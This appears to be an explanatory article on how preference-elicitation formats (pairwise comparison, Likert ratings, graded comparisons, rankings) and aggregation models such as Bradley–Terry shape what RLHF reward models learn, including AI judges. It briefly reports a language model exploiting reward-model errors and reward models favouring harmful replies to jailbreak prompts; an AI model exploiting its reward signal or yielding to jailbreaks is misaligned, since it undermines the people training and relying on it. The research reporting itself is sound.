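# How the design of preference elicitation shapes what reward models learn

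## How human judgments become a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. Developers use these numbers to train language models where no program can check an answer, such as on the tone of a reply or whether a reply to a dangerous question was safe. The network learns how to score responses from many thousands of verdicts on example responses, given by people (raters) or other AI models. The form of the question that raters or models answer, called the elicitation format, limits what the network can learn. For example, a rater who can only pick the better of two responses supplies different information from one who scores each response out of seven.

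### From a prompt to a trained model

Researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its standard form for chat assistants goes back to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The reward model learned to predict which response in each pair the contractor had ranked higher. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 unlabeled prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model toward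 answers with higher scores. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limited how much the language model could exploit errors in the reward model.

Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But the raters whose judgments trained InstructGPT's reward model agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

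Developers have since added other training signals, especially in mathematics and coding, where a program can verify the result. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on one of its open models, describes running RLHF after two other rounds of reinforcement learning, one on verifiable tasks and one on software engineering. Feedback from people or AI models remains the predominant method for work that can't be checked automatically, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

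A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Reinforcement learning is also sensitive to their sizes, because it raises the average reward, and a very low score pulls the average down more than a slightly low one.

### One request, four formats

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbor's dog barks all night. How many of my sleeping pills would keep it quiet?" Response A declines to give a dose, explains that the pills could kill the dog, and suggests a noise complaint. Response B warns that this is risky but gives a dose. A rater thinks A is clearly better. For the ranking, the rater also reads response C, a one-line refusal with no explanation, and response D, which gives the dose without a warning.

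| Format | What the rater does | Resulting data |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better response | prompt, A, B → A |
| Likert rating | Scores each response alone, from 1 to 7 | prompt, A → 6; prompt, B → 3 |
| Graded comparison | Picks the better response and says by how much, from 1 (slightly) to 3 (much) | prompt, A, B → A, by 2 |
| Forced ranking | Puts all four in order, with no ties | prompt → A, C, B, D |

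Each format has variants. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, let raters answer "equal" in a pairwise comparison. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a graded comparison from −3 to 3 without a zero, plus an option for pairs in which neither response was valid. They left out the tie to discourage noncommittal answers and make raters consider small differences more carefully. Their format is therefore also a forced-spread design, meaning one that stops raters from giving most items the same answer, whether by banning ties, requiring an order or fixing how many items may get each score. Forced ranking is another such design. The field uses some terms loosely. For example, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies "Likert scale" to the answer options of a graded comparison, while a Likert rating in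 the table is a score for one response.

The pairwise and ranking rows are ordinal data, which give only an order. The ranking A, C, B, D would look the same whether A and C were nearly equal in quality or far apart. Cardinal data also give the size of the differences. The Likert rows can be treated as cardinal only if the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 5 to 6, and nothing in the rater's instructions guarantees this. Bansal and colleagues describe their own 1–7 ratings as ordinal but fit a model to them as numbers, which is common practice. Graded comparisons carry the same uncertainty, since "much better" indicates a larger difference than "slightly better" but not how much larger.

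### Fitting the scores

For pairwise data, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for response A, and the difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. If the model scores A at 5 and B at 4, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31; if the rater chose B, it is about 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, so when the rater chose A, it nudges r(A) up and r(B) down. If the gap grew to 3, the loss for that choice would fall to about 0.05.

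The loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens and never reaches zero. If every rater picked A, then, taking this pair alone, a wider gap would always fit better. If 73 raters in 100 picked A, the best gap would be 1. So the size of the gap comes from how consistently raters choose A, and none of them has said how much better A is. (In practice a dataset seldom has many verdicts on the same pair, and the network pools evidence across similar ones.)

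Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing because the formula uses only their difference. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that answers written by their raters averaged zero. A score learned this way has no built-in level that means "acceptable". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that such a model is a proxy fitted to comparisons and gives no absolute measurement.

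For ratings, the standard loss is the squared error. If a rater gives response A a 6 and response B a 3, and the network predicts 5 and 4, the losses are (5 − 6)² = 1 and (4 − 3)² = 1, for an average of 1. Adding 10 to both predictions raises the average to 101, so the loss depends on the level of the predictions as well as the gap between them. The best fit is exactly 6 and 3, and once the network predicts those values, the loss no longer pushes the two scores further apart. When several raters score the same response, the best fit is their mean, so any differences in how they use the scale directly affect the target.

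Rating scales vary between systems. Bansal and colleagues first rescaled the ratings to lie between 0 and 1, while Wang and colleagues trained one of their models to predict helpfulness from 0 to 4. The two losses also treat ties differently. When two responses are both rated 5, the network learns that they are equally good. Bansal and colleagues discarded every "equal" verdict before fitting the pairwise loss, because a tie has no winner to learn from.

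Reward models usually learn from rankings and graded comparisons through the Bradley–Terry loss. A ranking is split into pairs, and a graded comparison typically loses its grade. Lambert notes that in its early work, Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary signal for training. Some losses do use the strength of the preference.

### What the rater perceives, what the format records, what the model learns

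The rater's judgment, the recorded label and the learned reward are distinct but easily confused. In the example, the rater sees that response B could kill an animal. The pairwise format records "A", the same label it would record if B's only fault were a spelling mistake. The network then learns a reward gap between A and B that depends on this label, every other label in the dataset and what the network can detect in the text.

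Ratings can also fail to record differences that raters perceive. Wang and colleagues had the same pairs of responses both rated on a five-point scale and compared. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. Raters may also use the scale differently, so that one gives a 3 and another a 5 for the same perceived danger, a problem known as scale-use heterogeneity.

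The word "chosen", the usual label for the winner of a pair, can also mislead. Lambert points out that a chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown with it. Response B tells someone how to drug a dog, but it is correctly judged better than response D, so it enters the dataset as chosen. Whether the reward model scores B as a good response depends on how often the data also contain pairs like A and B.

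The learned score can also track something the rater never meant to reward, because the network uses whatever features of a response predict the verdicts. In his lecture on preference data, Lambert (*Lecture 8*) lists honesty, harmlessness, tone, length, the rater's culture and the rating interface among the things combined in this one score. If careful refusals in the dataset happen to be long, the model may learn to reward length itself.

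### The disagreement over formats

Advocates of pairwise comparison argue that people can often tell which of two responses is better even when they can't say how good either one is. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a Shakespearean-style poem about roses and a lake, which is hard to rate but fairly easy to compare with another poem. Advocates of ratings answer that a comparison discards the level of quality, so it can't record that both responses were unacceptable. Graded comparisons are meant to recover the size of a difference without asking for an absolute score, and forced-spread designs are meant to counter a suspected tendency of raters to bunch their answers together. The choice between formats depends largely on whether the extra detail a format allows reflects what raters perceived or mostly their habits with numbers and the items they had just seen, which is an empirical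 question. The answer matters a lot for harmful responses, since a reward model can put every pair in the right order and still score a rude reply and a lethal one as about equally bad.

Lambert reports that almost everyone trains reward models on pairwise data, reduced to a chosen and a rejected response, and keeps ratings as supplementary information. InstructGPT already worked this way. Its raters scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and also ranked the responses, and the reward model learned from the rankings.

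### AI judges face the same choice

AI models now do much of the judging that people used to do. In his lecture on synthetic data, Lambert (*Lecture 7*) says AI feedback has become the default. He estimates that one human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Like a person, an AI judge needs a question and a set of answer options, and the choice of question and options affects its judgments.

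In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared pairwise judgments with separate scores, using four open models as judges. They built pairs of responses that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style, such as how assertive they sounded. When the judges compared the two responses on formatting alone, with a tie allowed, they declared a tie in 2% to 7% of cases. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases. In a second test, on more realistic conversations, the researchers added an irrelevant feature, such as flattery, to the losing response. This flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of those based on scores. The first test favors any format that readily produces equal scores, and it cannot show whether the seven-point scale would also miss small real differences.

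Limits on computation also favor scoring responses one at a time. Liu and colleagues mainly had their judges score single responses, from 0 to 9, because comparing pairs takes far more computation during training. Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs. But training data for single scores are harder to obtain, so *J1* (2025) describes a single-score judge that learns from pairwise verdicts instead. The judge receives a reward whenever its two scores fall in the right order. Scores of 9 and 8 receive the same reward as 9 and 2, so the judge's output looks cardinal although its training signal was ordinal.

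Some pipelines combine ratings with comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an AI judge that reasons about two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and grades the comparison from 1 (the first is far superior) to 6 (the second is). To save computation, NVIDIA compared each of 16 responses only with the next one in a circle. The reward comes from the helpfulness scores, and the comparison counts only when those are tied. In that case, the first response gains 3.5 minus the comparison grade and the second loses the same amount. If both responses get a 4 and the grade is 2, they end up at 5.5 and 2.5, three points apart. A pair with scores of 4 and 3 stays one point apart regardless of the comparison grade. This rule can therefore put two responses with equal ratings further apart than two with different ratings. In the later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026),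 the judge instead compares every response with one fixed response from another company's model, and the reward is the average of scores on separate criteria rather than one overall score.

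## The case for asking which response is better

Long before language models, psychologists and statisticians developed pairwise comparison to measure qualities that have no natural unit, such as the taste of meat or the seriousness of a crime.

### From crimes and roast pork to robots

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Louis Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offenses. They had to underline the more serious offense in each pair, even if they were guessing. No student rated how serious any offense was, but Thurstone used the vote shares to work out how far apart the offenses lay on a scale of seriousness. If 90% of people think offense A is worse than B, and only 55% think B is worse than C, then A and B should lie further apart than B and C.

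Thurstone set out the theory behind this in another paper of the same year, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He assumed that an item looks slightly different each time someone considers it, with these perceptions normally distributed around a typical value. A person comparing two items reports whichever looks better at that moment. In the simplest version, every item has the same spread, and the distance between two items is proportional to the point on the normal curve that matches the vote share. That point is 1.28 for 90% and 0.13 for 55%, so A is about ten times as far from B as B is from C. The crime data fitted this kind of model fairly well. For example, Thurstone's scale predicted that 83% of students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did.

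In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the formula that reward models now use. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same model for chess in 1929. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traces his interest to taste tests, where judgments are subjective and tasters do better with few samples at a time because they tire. The model gives each item a positive "worth" π, and the chance that item i beats item j is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). If the reward is the logarithm of the worth, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula for reward gaps. In practice the model gives results very close to Thurstone's.

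*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks. People watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers used 900 of these choices, made in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior for which they had no ready-made reward function. They used comparisons mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores", but they didn't report measurements of this consistency.

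An experiment in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether comparisons are easier to learn from than scores. A program that knew the true reward supplied either the winner of each pair of clips or the exact total reward of each clip. Learning from winners worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard for the network to predict. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better. Because the program's answers were always consistent, the experiment doesn't show whether people are more consistent when they compare clips than when they score them.

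In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether people judge chatbot responses more reliably by comparing them than by rating them. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of responses in both formats, with two annotators per item. Agreement, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48 when they rated single responses from 1 to 5 and 0.43 when they said which response was better and by how much. Agreement was 0.40 when only the preferred response was counted, not the size of the preference, and 0.38 when preferences were inferred from the ratings. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may have lowered agreement in both formats. The results are still some evidence against the idea that comparisons are generally more reliable, so the case for them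 depends more on a mathematical argument.

### Why a rater's private scale drops out

Suppose all raters perceive the same underlying quality q in a response, but each turns it into a score with a private function f. One rater's f may be generous, another's strict, and a third's may squeeze everything into the middle of the scale. As long as f is strictly increasing, meaning that higher quality always gets a higher score, then for every rater:

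f(q(A)) > f(q(B)) exactly when q(A) > q(B)

Here are two such raters using a seven-point scale:

| Response | Underlying quality | Generous rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Both raters would choose A over B and B over C, so their comparisons agree even though their ratings differ. If the strict rater scores only A and the generous rater scores only B, the dataset contains a 4 for A and a 6 for B, and a reward model fitted to those numbers learns that B is better.

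Thurstone noticed a similar effect within one person. Someone in a generous mood sees two handwriting specimens as both a little better than usual, so the mood affects the comparison less than it affects either judgment alone. He also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse and exaggerate the difference.

The cancellation holds only if a rater's score depends on q alone, and random error breaks this condition. Suppose raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the gap they perceive between two responses. A rater who perceives a gap of 0.5 picks the better response 62% of the time, while one who perceives a gap of 2 picks it 88% of the time. Most votes still go to the better response, but the vote share, and therefore the reward gap, depends on raters' private scales.

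The argument also fails when quality has several dimensions. Say response A scores 9 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, while B scores 4 and 8. A rater who gives safety 70% of the weight values A at 7.2 and B at 5.2. One who gives it 30% values A at 4.8 and B at 6.8. Their comparisons contradict each other because they weigh the dimensions differently, not because they distort a shared quality. Bradley reports something similar from food testing. The model usually fitted well, but when it failed, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

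Finally, both judgments in a pair must come from the same rater. A developer who converts old ratings into pairs could match the strict rater's 4 for A with the generous rater's 6 for B and record B as the chosen response, even though neither rater would have picked B.

### What the fit recovers when the formula is wrong

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes more than a consistent order. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive it from one set of assumptions: each response has a fixed true value, each rater adds a personal bias to each response, and the difference between a rater's biases on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. A rater's general generosity cancels out of this difference, but a dislike of one particular response does not.

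Real raters may not behave this way. For instance, the formula implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, but people sometimes choose wrongly no matter how obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what happens when the formula is false. The formula requires the odds to multiply, so if A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1. When the votes don't fit this rule, no set of scores can reproduce them. Training then approaches the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data and closeness measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

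This weighting can decide the ranking even when the raters' opinions stay the same. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, which can happen when different groups rank the three differently. If the dataset contains every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If it leaves out comparisons between A and C, A scores highest and C lowest. If it instead leaves out comparisons between A and B, B scores highest and A lowest.

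The judgments of Thurstone's students showed a milder conflict of this kind. In the direct comparison, 56% called homicide more serious than rape, but the fitted scale placed rape higher because of how the two compared with the other offenses. Thurstone thought the discrepancy might be due to chance.

Collecting more data won't correct the error caused by a wrong formula. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained one set of models on votes that followed the formula and another on votes that didn't. Both sets approached the same target scores, but after about 131,000 comparisons, their predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the votes followed the formula and 6.6 when they didn't. The formula holds if the chosen and rejected responses are generated independently. Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may fail when someone makes the chosen response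 by editing the rejected one.

How much this matters depends on how developers use the scores. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. They tried a simpler method, training an ordinary classifier to predict from a response alone whether it won its comparison. In over 12,000 runs with simulated raters, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, though Bradley–Terry was ahead when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. So the case for pairwise comparison doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. The test used best-of-n sampling with 500 responses, which depends on getting the order right, so the classifiers might fare differently in reinforcement learning.

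### Whose preferences win

A more serious problem arises when raters want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning against the alternatives:

BC(a) = average over all b of P(a preferred to b)

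The proof assumes that the data cover all pairs equally often. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate matches its actual win rate, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

The original Bradley–Terry paper includes pooled results from two tasters who disagreed. They compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. When their choices were combined, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times. These totals reflected neither taster's preferences, and Bradley's test on them found no clear difference between the diets.

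With harmful responses, the effect can be worse. Suppose a user asks for a five-day fasting plan before a wedding. Response X gives a cheerful, detailed plan, Y gives a plan with medical warnings, and Z refuses. Eight of ten raters find X slightly more useful than Y. The other two have treated people with eating disorders and think X could kill someone. The numbers below stand for how good or bad each response really is in the raters' eyes:

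| Response | Value to each of eight raters | Value to each of two raters | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: plan without warnings | 7 | −20 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Y: plan with warnings | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 60% |
| Z: refusal | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 10% |

Y has the highest average value and X the lowest, but X has the highest win rate, and the reward model learns the win-rate order. Replacing −20 with −2,000 would not change any votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a college admissions chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its users are wealthy and would rather read about something else.

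A reward model fitted to ratings by squared error can learn the average value, but only if raters report their values on a common scale with enough room for the extremes. On a 1–7 scale, the two worried raters could not rate X below 1, so X and Y would tie at an average of 5.8.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling comparisons produces a learned order that matches the order of average values if the differences between raters behave like random noise with the same spread for every response. Pooling can cause trouble when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses, such as those whose harm only a few raters recognize.

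Their analysis also links this danger to the format's main advantage. A response's Borda count equals the average, across raters, of the percentile at which each rater places it among the alternatives. Percentiles remove the difference between generous and strict raters, and for the same reason they remove the difference between a response a rater mildly dislikes and one the rater considers deadly.

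### How advocates answer the charge of lost information

Critics object that a comparison doesn't record how much better one response is. Thurstone answered that the distances between items can be recovered from vote shares, the percentage of judgments that favor each item. This works best when people disagree because two items are hard to tell apart. Thurstone set the condition that prejudices for or against particular features should not divide the group, and he called pooling different people a weak point in his crime study. Even without such a split, vote shares can mislead if some items are more ambiguous than others. In a worked example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, specimen B is preferred to A in 71% of judgments and C is preferred to B in 71%, although one gap is one and a half times as large as the other.

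Near-unanimous votes are also a poor measure of how much better one response is than another, because a few stray votes can change the estimate a lot. Sun and colleagues conclude from their analysis that raters should compare responses of fairly similar quality. That is sensible for ranking good answers, but such comparisons give little direct evidence of how much worse a lethal answer is than a rude one.

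Advocates can also reply that a ranking is enough to choose the best response. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, which may help with the differences in reward level between prompts that comparisons within a single prompt miss. And developers shouldn't always trust the strength of a preference. If the average value decided the outcome, a few raters with extreme views or a habit of exaggerating could outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, but also note that a Borda count gives raters reasons to misreport their preferences.

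Another answer is to keep the comparisons and change what the model learns from them. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of possible values for each response instead of a single score. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, but the model was not told which was which. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher than the safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Judging each response by the bottom end of its predicted range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

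The comparisons therefore contained useful information about disagreement that the single score had left out. But they couldn't show how much the issue mattered to the people who disagreed. Two raters who find the fasting plan slightly distasteful make the same choices as two who think it could kill someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average value from comparisons alone.

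## The case for scoring each response on a scale

Asking raters is the most direct way to learn how much an issue matters to them. A rater who thinks the fasting plan could kill someone can give it a 1, and one who finds it slightly distasteful can give it a 4.

### What a rating adds

Ratings can record that both responses in a pair are bad. In the sleeping-pill example, response B beats response D only because it adds a warning to the dose. On a seven-point scale, a rater can score them 3 and 1, both below the midpoint.

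Ratings also let developers compare responses to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the level of the scores for each prompt, so an excellent answer to a tax question could get the same score as a barely acceptable answer to a medical one. A developer who wants to block every response below a fixed score needs that score to represent the same quality for every prompt.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this advantage using real conversations between users and chatbots. An AI model inferred from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous response, producing about 186,000 labels on four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and tested it on 948 other responses to a variety of prompts. It separated the responses users liked from those they disliked much better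 than reward models trained on comparisons did, but the test favored it because the test labels came from the same source as its training data. On RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, it scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight other models. But it beat all eight on a harder benchmark designed to catch models that reward style over accuracy, scoring 69.7% against 62.8% for the next best.

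Absolute labels can also reflect a person's reasons for being unhappy with a response. For example, some users complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. After Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, the accuracy of the smaller of their two models rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on prompts where refusing was right, but fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless prompts, where it should have preferred the helpful answer.

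Another advantage is that each response needs only one judgment. Separate scoring also avoids judges changing their preference when two responses swap places. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which describes a reward model for AI-generated images, uses separate scores during reinforcement learning for these reasons. But its training also includes pairwise preferences, to help the model learn relative differences in quality. *RewardAnything* (2025) likewise warns that models trained on separate scores often miss such differences.

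Finally, raters can score each attribute separately, so the developer can decide later how to weigh safety against helpfulness instead of leaving that to each rater. Raters can also compare responses one attribute at a time, but then every pair needs several judgments.

### Choosing the scale

*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of rating how positive or negative a product review was: seven labeled points, a slider, and a blank line that raters clicked on. The study collected ten ratings per format for each of 100 Amazon reviews. It also tried a version of each format with separate scales for positive and negative feelings and a box to tick for neutral. The table shows the reliability of a single rater's score, where 1 would mean all the variation came from real differences between reviews.

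| Format | One scale | Separate positive and negative scales |
|---|---|---|
| Seven labeled points | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Blank line | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The slider was also the fastest format, though its starting position can bias answers. Averaging ten raters brought every format to at least 0.92, so the number of raters mattered more than the format. The material being rated also mattered, since the correlation between raters was only about 0.3 when Han and colleagues used the slider for chatbot replies.

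A scale with more points can record more information, but the benefit depends on how developers combine the answers. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers from −5 to 5. They then merged the 11 possible answers into five levels and into two. For each version, they predicted the spread of answers in one half of the group from the answers of a few people in the other half, using either simple averaging or a small neural network that had learned how individual answers relate to those of the group. To match the averaging method, the network needed 54% fewer raters with 11 points and 44% fewer with five, but almost as many with two.

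The difference arises because averaging ignores some detail. To estimate how many people would score an item below 3, it uses only whether each rater did, while the network also uses the exact scores. For instance, if someone who usually answers −4 gives a −1, other people probably like the item more than usual. On measures closer to reward-model training, the savings fell to 36% with an 11-point scale and 29% with a five-point scale. The network needs extra ratings to learn from. All the answers came from the 11-point scale, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would answer differently if they saw only five options.

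In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six AI judges score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Agreement between the average human score and the average AI score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so these results concern the range of numbers, not the number of options. The best range varied by task. For chatbot answers, 0–10 did better than 0–5 (0.570 against 0.517), and for judging how similar two sentences are, 0–100 did best. With only 25 items per task, these differences are weak evidence for any particular scale. Agreement varied much more between tasks than between scales. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.862 for toxicity and 0.517 for chatbot answers.

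The numbers used to label a scale can matter more than its width. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on 13 ranges, then converted all scores to a 0–100 scale. Replacing 0–5 with 0–10 or 0–100 moved 5% to 10% of scores by more than 10 points on five of six benchmarks, and 20% to 24% on the sixth, which tests instruction following. Unusual ranges distorted scores far more. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge's most common score was 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100.

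Telling the judge that a fully correct or excellent response earns the maximum made its scores more consistent across scales. On math problems, the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On a set of difficult open-ended prompts, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "excellent" is harder to define than "correct".

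Midpoints have a different problem. A 3 out of 5 can mean average quality, a mixture of good and bad, or no opinion. In the conversations Peng and colleagues studied, about 82% of users' next messages gave no clear feedback, and most of a sample of these were new requests. Because the cases that stayed neutral gave little information about quality, the researchers dropped them. But removing the midpoint can add noise, since neutral raters have to pick a side. When Kagrecha and colleagues reduced their data to two levels, they had to randomly assign neutral answers to one side or the other. A separate "can't judge" option would let raters reserve the midpoint for average responses.

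### When answers pile up

Raters don't always use the whole scale. For *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward model for the questions that peer reviewers ask about scientific papers. In a pilot, experts rated questions from 1 to 5 on the effort they demanded, their use of evidence and their grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the ratings were either 1 or 5, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no label for each attribute.

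This doesn't prove that the scale caused the problem. A question may either cite specific evidence or not, which leaves little for a rating of 3 to describe. However, the yes-or-no labels also removed the middle of the scale, which accounted for up to 15% of ratings and may have included borderline cases.

Sharma and colleagues didn't train a model on the pilot ratings, but the effect on a regression reward model is easy to work out. Suppose a response has a probability p of getting a 5 and otherwise gets a 1. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean:

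5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

If half the raters give a response a 5 and half give it a 1, the model learns a score of 3, the same score it would learn for a response that everyone considers mediocre. When ratings cluster at both ends, a middling prediction often reflects disagreement or uncertainty, and a developer who reads 3 as "acceptable" could let through a response that half the raters consider dangerous. The ranking of such responses is still useful, because the score rises with the share of raters who give a 5.

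The final IntelliAsk reward model predicts yes or no for each of three attributes and counts the yeses to give a score from 0 to 3. It matched the experts' labels 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the attribute.

When scores cluster at one end, a network can also reach a low error without learning to tell responses apart. If 80% of responses get a 5 and the rest get a 4, a network that predicts 4.8 for everything has an average squared error of 0.16. AI judges often produce data like this. The main judge in Kim and colleagues' experiments gave the top score on the 0–5 scale 78.9% of the time, although some of those scores were deserved because many of the answers were correct. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares AI judges' scores with workers' ratings, one judge gave almost everything an 8.

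*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the better response in a pair usually scored above 8 out of 10, but the worse one scored only slightly lower. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the better response a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs. When a judge scored the same response repeatedly, at least one in five scores differed from the one it gave most often.

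### Using the whole distribution

An AI judge assigns a probability to every possible score before it writes one, and these probabilities retain some of the lost detail. Suppose a judge puts 55% on a score of 5 for each of two responses, with the other 45% on 4 for the first response and on 1 for the second. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.55 and 3.2. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues that discarding this information is a major reason judges' scores conflict with their comparisons.

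Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using an AI judge's most likely score with using the average of its score distribution. Across four judges, the average led to more accurate choices between responses in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored responses separately from 1 to 9, without first writing an explanation, using the average raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. The most likely scores were equal for 17% of pairs, and the average picked the better response in 72% of those. On a 99-point scale, these ties rose to 20% of pairs. Lowering scores when the distribution showed a risk of a much worse result improved GPT-4o's accuracy slightly, to 88.4%.

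Asking a judge to reason before scoring can remove this extra information. When GPT-4o gave a brief explanation first, the standard deviation of its score distribution fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that the judge commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. When the distribution was averaged to produce a score, explaining first reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 72.7% for a small Llama model. Explanations usually helped when judges had to name the better of two responses. All four judges date from 2024, and the results may not apply to newer models trained to reason at length. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that using the distribution usually beats taking a single score, and that the best score range varies by judge and dataset.

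### Do the steps have to be equal?

A 4 is not twice as good as a 2, which is an old objection to ratings, but reward models don't need it to be. Adding 10 to every reward changes all the ratios without changing which responses reinforcement learning favors. A more serious problem is that averaging ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. If 1 means "could kill someone", 2 means "rude", 4 means "good" and 5 means "excellent", few people would consider these steps equal.

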